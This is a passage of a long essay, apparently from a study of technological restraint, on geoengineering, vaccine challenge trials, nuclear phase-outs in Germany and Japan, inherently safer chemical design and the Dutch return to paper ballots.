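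Opposition to geoengineering began at the research stage. Before 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 the annual number of papers had passed 50. Since 2010 researchers have twice tried to arrange an outdoor experiment, but neither had taken place by March 2023. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so governments rarely fund it, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Large countries seem unwilling to use geoengineering without experiments that measure the risks, but opponents object to the experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

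No accident prompted this restraint, and the evidence of who was responsible for it is fairly clear. Its extent is easy to overstate, though. AI Impacts does not find it surprising that governments have waited, because the method would work within months or a few years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. The lack of research does need explaining. The estimate of trillions also assumes that the risks are small compared with those of unchecked warming, which experiments would help to test. The restraint may not last either. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly present such methods as a potential emergency remedy.

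### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, thousands of volunteers receive the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose the volunteers to the disease, so they need fewer people and less time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part, but the first challenge trial of a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Researchers were interested too, and *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces three major efforts to set up such studies in 2020 and 2021.

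AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) gives two estimates of how much time challenge trials could have saved. The cautious estimate is two months. It assumes that researchers had finished preparing by July 2020, when the ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began, and that a challenge trial takes two months instead of the four those trials took. The more aggressive estimate is six months, and assumes that researchers exposed volunteers directly to sick people from March 2020, with no preparation. AI Impacts calls this second estimate very speculative, partly because manufacturers might not have been able to produce the vaccine any sooner.

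It then spreads the pandemic's estimated toll in the United States, $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months. Two months would account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. A second method compares American deaths in the year before vaccines were widely available with deaths in the year after. The difference is about 10,000 a month, so a vaccine two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 people. AI Impacts considers both figures underestimates. The second still seems the better guide, because the first assumes that an earlier vaccine would have shortened the pandemic by two months, but 430,000 Americans died in the year after vaccines arrived.

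The two-month saving is also doubtful. By AI Impacts' own account, preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Researchers who started in March 2020 and needed eight months would have been ready in November, just as the ordinary trials were finishing. They would have had to prepare in less than six months to save any time, and in four to save the full two months. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that puts the saving at between one and eight months, or between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The upper figure for years of life is exactly eight times the lower, so that estimate depends almost entirely on the number of months saved.

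The restraint came from institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether research on people is ethical. Congress created them in 1974 after a series of scandals. In one, researchers at the Willowbrook School in New York ran hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children until 1971. A board risks disgrace if it approves a harmful study but gets little credit for approving a useful one, so it has a strong reason to be cautious.

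Willowbrook was an abuse, not an accident, but it helped produce rules that still constrained vaccine researchers half a century later. Those rules did not end challenge trials, and researchers around the world ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. American lawmakers had fixed the practice by adding a safeguard, whose drawbacks became obvious only in an emergency.

### Who could have captured the value?

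AI Impacts itself raises the main doubt about these cases. The benefits to society would have been worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but it is unclear who could have captured them, so the temptation that anyone actually resisted may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering might gain the world trillions of dollars a year, but it puts the net gain to a large country on the order of $10 billion in one passage and at least tens of billions in another. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. Oil companies might gain a little, but they would risk a backlash in important markets. A government that declines to spend billions when most of the benefit would go to other countries may be waiting for someone else to pay.

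The project's account of the vaccine makers is inconsistent. According to the AI Impacts case study, Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions in extra profit by reaching the market two months earlier. According to the later summary, this is doubtful because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. A company that can sell every dose it makes, whether this year or next, does not gain much by starting sooner.

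Drug companies, however, spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so a faster method is worth money to them even if it does not increase sales. Health agencies exist to save lives and fund research that will never earn them money, so a large benefit to the public is a real incentive for them, even if a weaker one than profit.

Still, the doubt makes the cases much less impressive. They show that scientists, campaigners and ethics committees can block something of great public value when no single actor would get most of that value. A sceptic can accept this and keep most of their position, because the argument from competition is about what a state or firm could gain for itself. To answer that argument, the project would need a case in which one company or government could have kept most of the value but held back out of concern for other people.

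## The view that giving up a technology can cost more than its hazard

Counting cases of restraint does not show whether it was wise. For example, nobody knows whether the strep A trials that the FDA banned would have produced a working vaccine, and nobody could find out while the ban lasted. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made such losses central to his theory of safety in *Searching for Safety* (1988).

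### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky objected to the rule that nobody should try a new technology until someone has shown it is harmless. He thought the rule defeated itself, because people learn most of what they know about a technology's dangers by using it. A society that forbids a trial avoids its errors but also misses what people would have learned from it, including how to make the technology safer. The dispute over outdoor geoengineering experiments is circular in this way, because researchers would use the experiments to find out whether the method is safe.

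He also argued that an activity is often both safe and dangerous. His example was jogging, which makes a heart attack more likely during the run and less likely the rest of the time. Someone who looked only at the run would advise against jogging. A ban on a drug or a power station removes some protection along with the harm. The lost protection is harder to notice because nobody can name the people it would have saved.

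People in rich countries have sturdier houses, better food and more hospitals, so an earthquake or epidemic tends to kill fewer of them. Wildavsky inferred that a rule that makes a society poorer also makes it less safe, even when the rule removes a real hazard. But we can't predict from the general link between wealth and safety how many deaths a particular ban will cause, and a country that bans a pesticide with an equally cheap replacement loses hardly any wealth.

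Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, with resilience, which is the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. A city that anticipates a flood builds a wall as high as its engineers think necessary. A resilient city has money, vehicles and doctors that it can use in a flood, a fire or an epidemic. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and know how to prevent. He thought that using it for other dangers wastes resources on some that never occur and leaves less for the ones that do. Because he considered most future dangers uncertain, he wanted societies to rely mainly on resilience.

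The people harmed by a trial are often not the people who benefit from its lessons. Wildavsky's preference for many small trials reduces this problem by keeping each error small, but it doesn't compensate anyone who is hurt.

### What Germany's closures cost

The best measurements of what giving up a technology can cost come from nuclear power, because economists can track the fuel burned in its place. Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and its last three reactors in April 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated the effects of the first closures.

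Fuel prices, demand and the supply of renewable power were also changing, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would mislead. The economists trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German power plant would generate in each hour, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that they used the model to compare generation with the closures to generation if the reactors had kept running. The difference at each plant is their estimate of the closures' effect.

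Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even when the model allowed for faster investment in renewables. In the published article, Jarvis and colleagues estimate the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from the higher risk of death caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

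The article's abstract gives no death toll. An estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from the 2019 working paper, whose results AI Impacts summarises. In that version, the extra operating costs were $1.6 billion a year and the damage from carbon emissions was $1.8 billion. Even without counting the deaths, these two costs were together 17 times the gain from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste, which was only $0.2 billion. Because the published range of costs is wide, it is safer to treat 1,100 as a rough estimate.

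Other estimates are much higher. The campaign group WePlanet estimates that Germany's nuclear exit led to more than 24,000 premature deaths in total, which it calls roughly six times the most pessimistic estimates for Chernobyl. That implies a worst case of about 4,000 Chernobyl deaths, but some published estimates are in the tens of thousands.

### Did the German cost last?

Deschenes reports that the effects of the closures persisted through 2019. In *Nuclear phase-out*, Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) followed carbon dioxide emissions from German fossil fuels for longer. They compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's emissions before the phase-out. For about six years, real Germany emitted more than the synthetic one. The gap began to close in 2017 and was gone by 2023, mainly because Germany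 built a lot of renewable power and burned less coal.

*Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown* (Renuart and Li, 2024), an earlier study that used the same method, found no such recovery. However, its data end in 2019 and cover total emissions, including those from industrial processes such as making cement, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Even if Germany did close the gap with its neighbours' average, it may still have burned more coal in 2023 than it would have if it had kept its old reactors alongside its new wind farms. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate that without the shutdowns fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 per cent of German electricity, instead of the 46.92 per cent reported for 2023.

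How much harm the phase-out did depends on whether Germany would have built as many renewables if it had kept its reactors. If the phase-out caused the building boom, the harm was largely temporary, but if Germany would have built the renewables anyway, every closed reactor continued to mean more coal or gas. It is hard to separate the two policies because none of these comparisons has data from a Germany that kept its reactors, and the political movement that opposed nuclear power also wanted renewables.

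### What Japan's closures cost

Japanese utilities also replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people responded by using less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. These deaths are separate from any caused by pollution. They roughly fit Wildavsky's link between wealth and safety, since households that could afford less heating had less protection from the cold.

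An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that the price rise had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the published article no longer makes that claim. In a brief on the earlier version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues put the accident's toll at 1,362 deaths, with 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They thought higher prices would probably cause more deaths than that within four years, an average of at least 340 a year, if their estimates held for the whole country.

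The comparison isn't quite the right one for judging the shutdown. Closing reactors could only prevent deaths in a later accident, and Fukushima's toll is at best a rough indication of how many those might be. The government might also have protected people by subsidising their heating, in which case some of the deaths after the shutdown resulted from how it handled prices and not from the closures alone.

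The evacuation deaths complicate the argument for both sides. AI Impacts doubts that they should be attributed to the nuclear disaster, unless more people would have died by staying. If evacuating people was more dangerous than leaving them where they were, the precaution caused most of the deaths usually blamed on the accident.

### A comparison in numbers

Suppose a country closes reactors that generate 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Germany's first closures removed close to this much, if the 12 gigawatts Deschenes reports would have run about nine-tenths of the time. AI Impacts gives average death rates of 25 per TWh for coal, 3 for natural gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. At those rates, replacing the reactors entirely with coal would kill about 2,500 people a year and replacing them with gas about 300, while the reactors would have killed three. The working paper's estimate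 of 1,100 falls between the figures for gas and coal.

The estimated death toll from closing nuclear reactors is much lower if cleaner sources replace them. The industry news service World Nuclear News, in *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*, reports estimates by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers for a shutdown of every American reactor. Pollution would kill 5,200 more people in a year if coal, gas and oil filled the gap, but 260 more with a much larger supply of renewables. American reactors generate about 800 TWh a year, so 260 deaths is about 33 per 100 TWh.

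Expected yearly deaths from accidents equal the chance of an accident in any year multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Closing the reactors saves lives only if that number exceeds the yearly deaths from the replacement power. The table shows how often accidents would have to happen at the closed reactors for the two to be equal. It first assumes 4,000 deaths per accident, the number WePlanet's comparison implies for Chernobyl, and then a hypothetical accident that kills 25 times as many.

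| Replacement | Deaths a year | Break-even frequency if an accident kills 4,000 | Break-even frequency if an accident kills 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All coal | 2,500 | Once in 1.6 years | Once in 40 years |
| Coal and imports, as in Germany | 1,100 | Once in 3.6 years | Once in 91 years |
| All gas | 300 | Once in 13 years | Once in 333 years |
| Mostly renewables | 33 | Once in about 120 years | Once in about 3,000 years |

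No plausible accident rate justifies replacing reactors with coal. To justify it, a dozen German reactors would together need to have an accident as bad as Chernobyl every year or two, and there has been only one worldwide. Closure becomes arguable only towards the bottom right of the table, where the replacement is clean and the accident is far worse than most estimates of any past accident.

The death rates are uncertain. Nobody can identify the individual people killed by a coal plant, so researchers use exposure to pollutants to estimate the number. *Environmental Burden of Disease due to Emissions of Hard Coal- and Lignite-Fired*, a study of German plants, says that its estimate is too low because it omits heavy metals in food and summer ozone. The table also counts only deaths, so it leaves out coal's greater damage to the climate and the fact that a reactor accident can force people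 to leave their homes for years.

### The substitute determines much of the cost

The most common reply to the German study is that the harm came from coal, not from giving up nuclear power. The rows above support this, since changing only the substitute reduces deaths by a factor of about 75. A country that had closed its coal plants first and its reactors later could have given up nuclear power with far less harm. Loiacono and colleagues think better planning of the replacement could have reduced Germany's temporary costs.

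But a government that closes a working plant in a hurry has to rely on whatever other plants can supply more power at once. A clean substitute that will be ready in ten years does not prevent deaths in the first winter. In Germany, the replacement power came from coal plants. When steam generator problems closed the San Onofre nuclear station in California in 2012, it came largely from gas plants. Loiacono and colleagues cite an estimate that this added about nine million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first year.

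The reply therefore narrows Wildavsky's claim without refuting it. The nuclear studies show that giving up a technology can kill more people than keeping it, and that an official who counts only the hazard removed will miss this. The studies are less useful for technologies not yet adopted, because nobody can measure what people would have learned from a forbidden trial, whereas economists know what a reactor supplies and what it will displace.

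### Averages and rare catastrophes

An average taken from past accidents can be badly wrong when most of the danger comes from rare events. Suppose a technology kills 100,000 people once in a thousand years. Its average toll is 100 deaths a year, but there is a 95 per cent chance that a fifty-year record will contain no such event and show an average close to zero. If the record contained one, the average would be about 2,000 a year.

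The figure of 0.03 deaths per TWh for nuclear power depends largely on a single event. According to AI Impacts, most of the deaths behind it came from the Fukushima evacuation. Averages are even less reliable for some statistical distributions. If the chance of an accident larger than a given size falls only in inverse proportion to that size, or more slowly, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the number of people who could die limits the average, but each new record accident may still kill more people than all the earlier ones combined.

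This reply is stronger for some parts of the table than for others. If gas is the replacement, the break-even frequency for the imaginary accident is once in 333 years for a dozen reactors, or once in 4,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have already run for several times that long in total without such a toll, on all but the highest estimates for Chernobyl. If the replacement is mostly renewables, the frequency is once in about 36,000 reactor-years. That is longer than all the world's reactors have run, so their record is too short to rule out an accident that frequent. The case for closing reactors because of rare catastrophes is therefore reasonable if the substitute is clean, but poor if it is coal.

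*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, takes extreme events seriously but warns against looking at them alone. It suggests that the fixation on nuclear risk after Fukushima may hide the harm from air pollution, for which it cites a World Health Organization figure of seven million deaths a year worldwide. It also notes that its results come mostly from second-generation reactors. The accident record of old designs may be a poor guide to new ones, which could be safer or could fail in unfamiliar ways.

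### Errors that nobody can recover from

Wildavsky's theory is weakest where one mistake could end the series of trials, because trial and error works only if somebody survives the error and can use the lesson. If each trial carries a one per cent chance of destroying a society, the society has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them. Wealth also provides no resilience against a disaster that destroys the wealth itself, along with the hospitals and the people who would have rebuilt them.

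The reply applies much better to the self-copying products that Bill Joy feared, or to an imagined world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household ingredients, than to nuclear power. In those cases, people might learn that an experiment was a mistake too late to do anything about it. Chernobyl did terrible and lasting harm, but other countries survived it and their engineers could study what went wrong.

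A defender of Wildavsky can answer that people could warn of unrecoverable error with almost any new technology, and that refusing a technology may be irreversible too. Nobody can bring back a person who died of a disease while regulators blocked trials of a vaccine. So those who give such a warning should be able to explain how the harm would spread, why people could not stop it in time and why they could not rebuild afterwards. If they can, even a low probability of that harm may justify a ban, because the usual argument for learning from errors no longer applies.

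Even then, smaller trials may be safe to run. The guidelines that replaced the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, for example, let scientists keep learning from the experiments that were still allowed. A brief test of a few particles in the stratosphere is also much easier to stop than a programme that cools the planet. But this compromise works only if small trials stay small, which is doubtful for anything that can reproduce, and if they reveal the dangers of large ones. If a hazard appears only at full scale, the small trials can all go well and leave people overconfident.

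## The view that hazardous systems should be made simpler, not abandoned

The dispute over Germany's reactors was about whether to run or close them. Engineers often look for another option, which is to keep the service people want but redesign the system that provides it so that its worst accident does much less harm. Charles Perrow's work explains why adding safeguards to a complicated system may not be enough. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, set out what to do instead.

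### Why safeguards can cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow sorted systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so fast, or in such a fixed order, that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. Perrow's example of a linear system, the opposite of a complex one, is the assembly line, where a failure halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with anything else. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. Nuclear power stations, aircraft and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so he expects small failures in them to combine into disasters.

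The usual remedy after an accident is to add another alarm, valve or backup pump. Each new part can fail, mislead the operators or disturb other parts. The Chernobyl reactor went out of control in 1986 while its operators were testing a safety system. This argument is strongest for safeguards that act on the process itself, such as automatic shutdown systems, and weaker for a concrete wall or a tanker's second hull, which have few ways of interacting with other parts.

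Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system works, not because they are frequent. He therefore judged whether to live with a system by how much harm its worst accident could do and how much society would lose without it. He wanted societies to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He thought they could not do without shipping and stood to gain a lot from recombinant DNA, so he wanted to restrict both and make them less risky. He would have tolerated and improved chemical plants, aircraft, mines and cars.

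After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) still held that regulation could not prevent every such disaster, but he thought people could make some systems less complex and less tightly coupled. He thought air traffic control had become safer in this way, through better organisation and equipment.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that had very few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small mistakes.

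The Berkeley researchers disagreed with Perrow mainly about who should make decisions. Perrow thought that complexity requires operators who are free to investigate and improvise, that tight coupling requires operators who follow central orders at once, and that no organisation could meet both needs well. The researchers saw organisations doing so. An aircraft carrier, for example, runs on strict hierarchy most of the time, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing if something looks wrong.

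This is good evidence that organisation affects how often accidents happen. It is weaker evidence that a system is safe enough, because a few decades are too short to reveal the risk of a very rare disaster. Carriers also have unusual advantages, since the navy pays for constant practice and commanders can suspend flying. A company that loses money every hour it is shut down may find these advantages hard to copy. But Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he accepts that system accidents are rare, so even a long safe record does not count against it.

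### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so what escaped quickly turned to vapour. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the consequences would have been much less severe if the liquid had been cooler or the control room further away. Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, drew the more general lesson that engineers should eliminate hazards where they can, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) dates this lesson to his 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

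Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design and divide it into four strategies. The first is to minimise, which means keeping less of a hazardous material on site, as many chemical companies did after the leak at Bhopal. The second is to substitute a less dangerous material, as water plants do when they replace chlorine gas with bleach. The third is to moderate the hazard by using the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of Alfred Nobel, who invented dynamite in 1867 by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material, which made it safer to handle.

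The last strategy, to simplify, means removing equipment that can fail or that people can misuse, which is narrower than simplification in the general sense. *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007), by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a sewage plant in Portland, Oregon, that switched from chlorine gas to bleach in 2005. Pumps could feed in the bleach, so the plant no longer needed evaporators to heat pressurised liquid chlorine into gas.

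Perrow worried about how failures combine, while Kletz focused on how much hazardous material they could release. A plant with very little toxic material can still have a system accident, but the accident may not affect people nearby. Kletz's approach can therefore work even if Perrow is right that nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for AI systems in *Unsafe at any AUC*, preferring designs without points of hazard to designs that need controls.

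However, this approach works only if engineers can separate the hazard from the benefit. Chlorine doesn't have to be delivered as a gas to kill germs, but making a nuclear bomb harmless would also make it useless.

### Methyl isocyanate after Bhopal

The Bhopal plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked in 1984. It was an intermediate, produced in one step and consumed in another. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* explains that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as it was made, a broken pipe could have released only a few kilograms, whereas a storage tank could release about a hundred tons. Kletz's advice was already several years old when the leak happened. Within a year of Bhopal, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates.

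The owners of the plant at Institute, West Virginia, were much slower to act. Union Carbide controlled both this plant and the one at Bhopal when the Bhopal accident happened in 1984, so the managers at Institute can hardly have missed the warning. Yet successive owners kept storing methyl isocyanate there for decades. In 2008 an explosion at the plant killed two workers. Bayer CropScience, the owner by then, cut the stock and in 2011 stopped making the chemical there, about 26 years after Bhopal. Even after a terrible accident, and with a known remedy, not every owner acted quickly while storage was still legal and useful.

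### Chlorine gas at Blue Plains

The Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington is four miles from the US Capitol. On 11 September 2001 it held six to ten rail cars of chlorine and sulphur dioxide, depending on the account. It used the chlorine to disinfect sewage and the sulphur dioxide to remove leftover chlorine before the water reached the river. Managers feared that if a full 90-ton car ruptured, the gas could kill people up to ten miles away.

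Leonnig and Hsu (2001) report in *Fearing Attack, Blue Plains Ceases Toxic Chemical Use* that, in the weeks that followed, the plant's managers asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whether they could stop disinfecting sewage while they removed the chemicals. EPA officials discouraged this because a waiver could take months and cause an outcry. They suggested protecting the chemicals with concrete barricades, garages or buried tanks, but the plant's engineers judged these repairs unworkable or too slow. Instead, the plant moved the tank cars out at night under guard and rigged up a temporary system for sodium hypochlorite, a strong liquid bleach. Some of the system's tanks came from another utility that had rejected them for cosmetic flaws.

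Hawkins, later the utility's general manager, told Congress in *Preventing Chemical Terrorism* that the temporary system was running within 60 days of the attacks, although GAO dates it to April 2002. A permanent system followed in October 2003. Hawkins put the total cost at $16.4 million, while GAO put it at almost $13 million. The plant's yearly chemical bill rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million. But the plant became simpler to run. Bleach stays liquid when it spills, so employees needed less training and had fewer accidents.

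The attacks explain how quickly the plant switched to bleach better than they explain why it switched. Military neighbours and public interest groups had been asking for bleach since 1991, and the plant was already building a permanent system when the attacks happened. The attacks also didn't persuade everyone in the city. The Army Corps of Engineers, which treats Washington's drinking water, planned its switch from chlorine gas to bleach for as late as January 2010, according to the city's water authority (DC WASA, 2009).

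The conversion was cheap for the danger it removed. If the plant spreads the $16.4 million over 20 years and adds $1.2 million a year for chemicals, the cost is about $2 million a year. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the conversion has to prevent one death every five years, on average, to be worthwhile. GAO cites a 2004 White House estimate that an attack on a chlorine rail car in a city could kill up to 17,500 people. Preventing a release that bad would justify the cost even if it would otherwise happen only once in nearly 90,000 years. Preventing one that killed 1,000 people would justify it if the release would otherwise happen once in 5,000 years. Germany's reactor closures, with coal as a main substitute, look much worse on a similar calculation.

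### How many other plants converted

GAO's *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2006) reports a survey of American sewage plants serving at least 100,000 people each. Of the 206 that replied, 56 per cent did not use chlorine gas. Another 85 did, and 20 of those planned to stop. In a 2009 survey that Hawkins cites, 66 per cent of the clean water agencies that responded had stopped using chlorine gas.

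Across plants of all sizes, conversion was less common. *Leading Water Utilities Secure Their Chemicals*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that campaigned for conversion, identified 554 converted water plants in 47 states. Of these, 235 treated drinking water, 315 treated sewage and four did both. At least 2,600 others still used large amounts of chlorine gas. On those figures, fewer than one plant in five had converted, though the survey may have missed some. Conversion was much rarer in industry as a whole. In 2006 Lipton reported that at least 225 industrial plants had moved to less dangerous chemicals since the attacks, out of about 14,000 that held large quantities of extremely hazardous substances.

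GAO's 2007 report lists what 23 large sewage plants spent or expected to spend on equipment and construction. The median was $2.6 million, and the range was about $650,000 to $13.1 million.

| Plant | Million gallons a day | Replacement | Cost | What affected the cost |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Blue Plains, Washington | 307 | Bleach | $13.0 million | New storage buildings; temporary system first |
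| Northeast, Philadelphia | 190 | Bleach | $2.6 million | No need to remove leftover chlorine |
| Back River, Baltimore | 150 | Bleach | $3.3 million | Had to remove leftover chlorine |
| Chesapeake-Elizabeth, Virginia | 21 | Bleach | $1.2 million | Could upgrade an existing building |
| Nansemond, Virginia | 17 | Bleach | $1.7 million | Needed a new building |
| Western Branch, Maryland | 20 | Ultraviolet light | $4.0 million (planned) | Costlier equipment, but no bleach deliveries |

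Smaller changes could be much cheaper. In an earlier Center for American Progress survey of many kinds of facilities, roughly half of those that gave a cost had spent less than $100,000.

### Why some plants kept the gas

Running costs discouraged many managers. In GAO's 2006 survey, 58 plants reported higher annual costs after switching, 11 reported little change and one reported a fall. Sewage plants also had other expensive work to do. Washington and Cincinnati each faced $1 billion to $2 billion in capital improvements, and spending to remove a hazard that had not yet killed anyone nearby had to compete with spending on sewers that were already overflowing.

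Federal law gave plants a reason to switch from chlorine gas to bleach but did not require it. Any plant with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine gas had to write a plan for preventing and responding to accidents. A plant that switched to bleach was exempt from this requirement and from some workplace safety rules. At the Portland plant, avoiding these rules saved enough to cut yearly disinfection costs from about $412,000 to $303,000, even though bleach cost more than gas. *Fallout from the Clean Air Act: Getting Rid of the Gas* describes the influence of such rules on a Virginia sanitation district, which converted seven of its nine regional plants.

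The danger also differed from plant to plant. Of the 85 large plants still using gas in GAO's survey, 59 kept it in one-ton containers and only nine in rail cars like those at Blue Plains. A leak from a one-ton container would affect a much smaller area, so the owner had less to gain from removing the gas. Many of these plants improved security instead. After the attacks, 41 restricted access to the chlorine, and 30 made other improvements to the storage area, such as cameras or better fences.

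But differences in danger explain only some of the delay. In 1999, 62 sewage plants reported that a major chemical release could affect at least 100,000 people. Only 12 had stopped using chlorine gas by 2003, and three more followed, according to an article republished by NACWA, the clean water agencies' association. Most of the people at risk probably did not know they were, and they had no direct say in which disinfectant a plant bought. Hawkins, whose own plant had converted, still opposed a federal mandate and wanted local communities to decide. Local choice respects real differences between plants, but it also lets a community keep a hazard that could drift into a neighboring community.

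### Does the hazard just move somewhere else?

Critics of simplification can argue that it often moves a hazard instead of removing it. Blue Plains, for example, sent its tank cars elsewhere, and its managers would not say where. Switching to bleach can also move the hazard, because many bleach manufacturers make it from chlorine gas that they receive in bulk. A sewage plant may therefore remove the gas from its own neighbourhood while a factory elsewhere handles more of it.

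The replacement can also bring its own hazards. Bleach loses strength in storage, so plants need more truck deliveries, and Western Branch chose ultraviolet light partly to avoid the extra traffic. At a Cincinnati plant, trucks delivered bleach to several places, which the manager thought made accidental mixing with ammonia or another chemical more likely. Water Technology's *Chlorine gas disinfection* warns drinking-water utilities about chlorate and perchlorate, contaminants that bleach can introduce but chlorine gas is not expected to produce in appreciable amounts. Other industries face similar trade-offs. Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* notes that engineers may have to raise the pressure or temperature of a process to reduce the amount of material it holds.

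These objections are good reasons to check the whole supply chain, but some hazards are still worse than others. Spilled bleach does not form a cloud that can kill people miles away, as chlorine gas can. Moving chlorine gas from a city to a remote factory also puts fewer people in danger, though it does not protect people who live near the factory or the railway. In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine in a rural area, killing nine people and injuring at least 529.

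Some replacements remove more of the hazard than others. Two Florida sewage plants in GAO's 2007 report chose to make their own bleach from salt, water and electricity, so they needed no chlorine gas from a supplier. One did so partly out of concern that hurricanes could interrupt bleach deliveries. Ultraviolet light avoids chlorine, but it may not work well in cloudy water, and the equipment usually costs more.

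## Returns to paper ballots, physical controls and manual operation

The sewage plants that gave up chlorine gas changed to a different chemical, but election officials, navies and carmakers have sometimes gone back to an older method. These returns are useful evidence because people already knew what the older method could do. They also test the belief that people will not accept a slower or plainer technology once they have had a faster one.

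### The Dutch go back to the pencil

In March 2006, 97.7 per cent of Dutch municipalities used voting machines. Nineteen months later, no municipality could legally use one.

The change began with a group of computer experts who called themselves "We Do Not Trust Voting Computers". *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, a case study by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), describes their work on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. They got one of the machines to play chess, which implied that anyone able to replace its software could also make it miscount votes. They also warned that someone outside a polling station might learn how people had voted by picking up the machine's radio emissions.

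The Dutch intelligence service then tested machines from another supplier, SDU. The machines gave off a different signal for each party's list of candidates, and a listener could record these signals from tens of metres away. According to NDI's *Netherlands*, the responsible minister withdrew approval for all 1,200 SDU machines on 30 October 2006, three weeks before a general election. Amsterdam voted with pencils, while some other cities switched to Nedap machines.

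Two commissions followed. The first, which NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* summarises, concluded that the interior ministry knew too little about the technology and had come to depend on the companies that sold it. The Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007) preferred paper because any voter can understand and watch the process, and because officials can recount the ballots, whereas a Nedap machine could only reprint the same total. The government announced on the day of publication that it would withdraw the rules for approving machines. Four days later, in a case the campaigners had brought, a court decertified every Nedap machine. NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) adds that Nedap appealed without success.

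The campaigners had shown that somebody could attack the machines, but not that anybody had. The losses from giving them up were modest. Hand counting is slow and prone to error, and municipalities reported that it needed many more staff. Between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent of paper votes were invalid or blank. With the 9.9 million voters that the Commission assumed in its costings, that is 30,000 to 39,000 votes, about half the number needed to win one of the 150 seats in the lower house. Blind voters lost more, because they cannot use a paper ballot unaided, whereas some municipalities had fitted their machines with audio.

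A new Nedap machine cost about €5,000, so buying one for each of the country's roughly 9,000 polling stations would have cost about €45 million. The Commission wanted the use of pencils to be temporary and recommended a printer that would produce a paper ballot for the voter to check, and a separate scanner to count the ballots. The hardware would have cost about €60.9 million, excluding custom software and shielding against radio emissions. Consultants reported in *Nieuwe wijze van stemmen in het stemlokaal* that the shielding was the most complex requirement. In May 2008 the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that it was dropping the printer but might return to the idea later. The Netherlands therefore stayed with pencils partly because a safer machine was hard to build.

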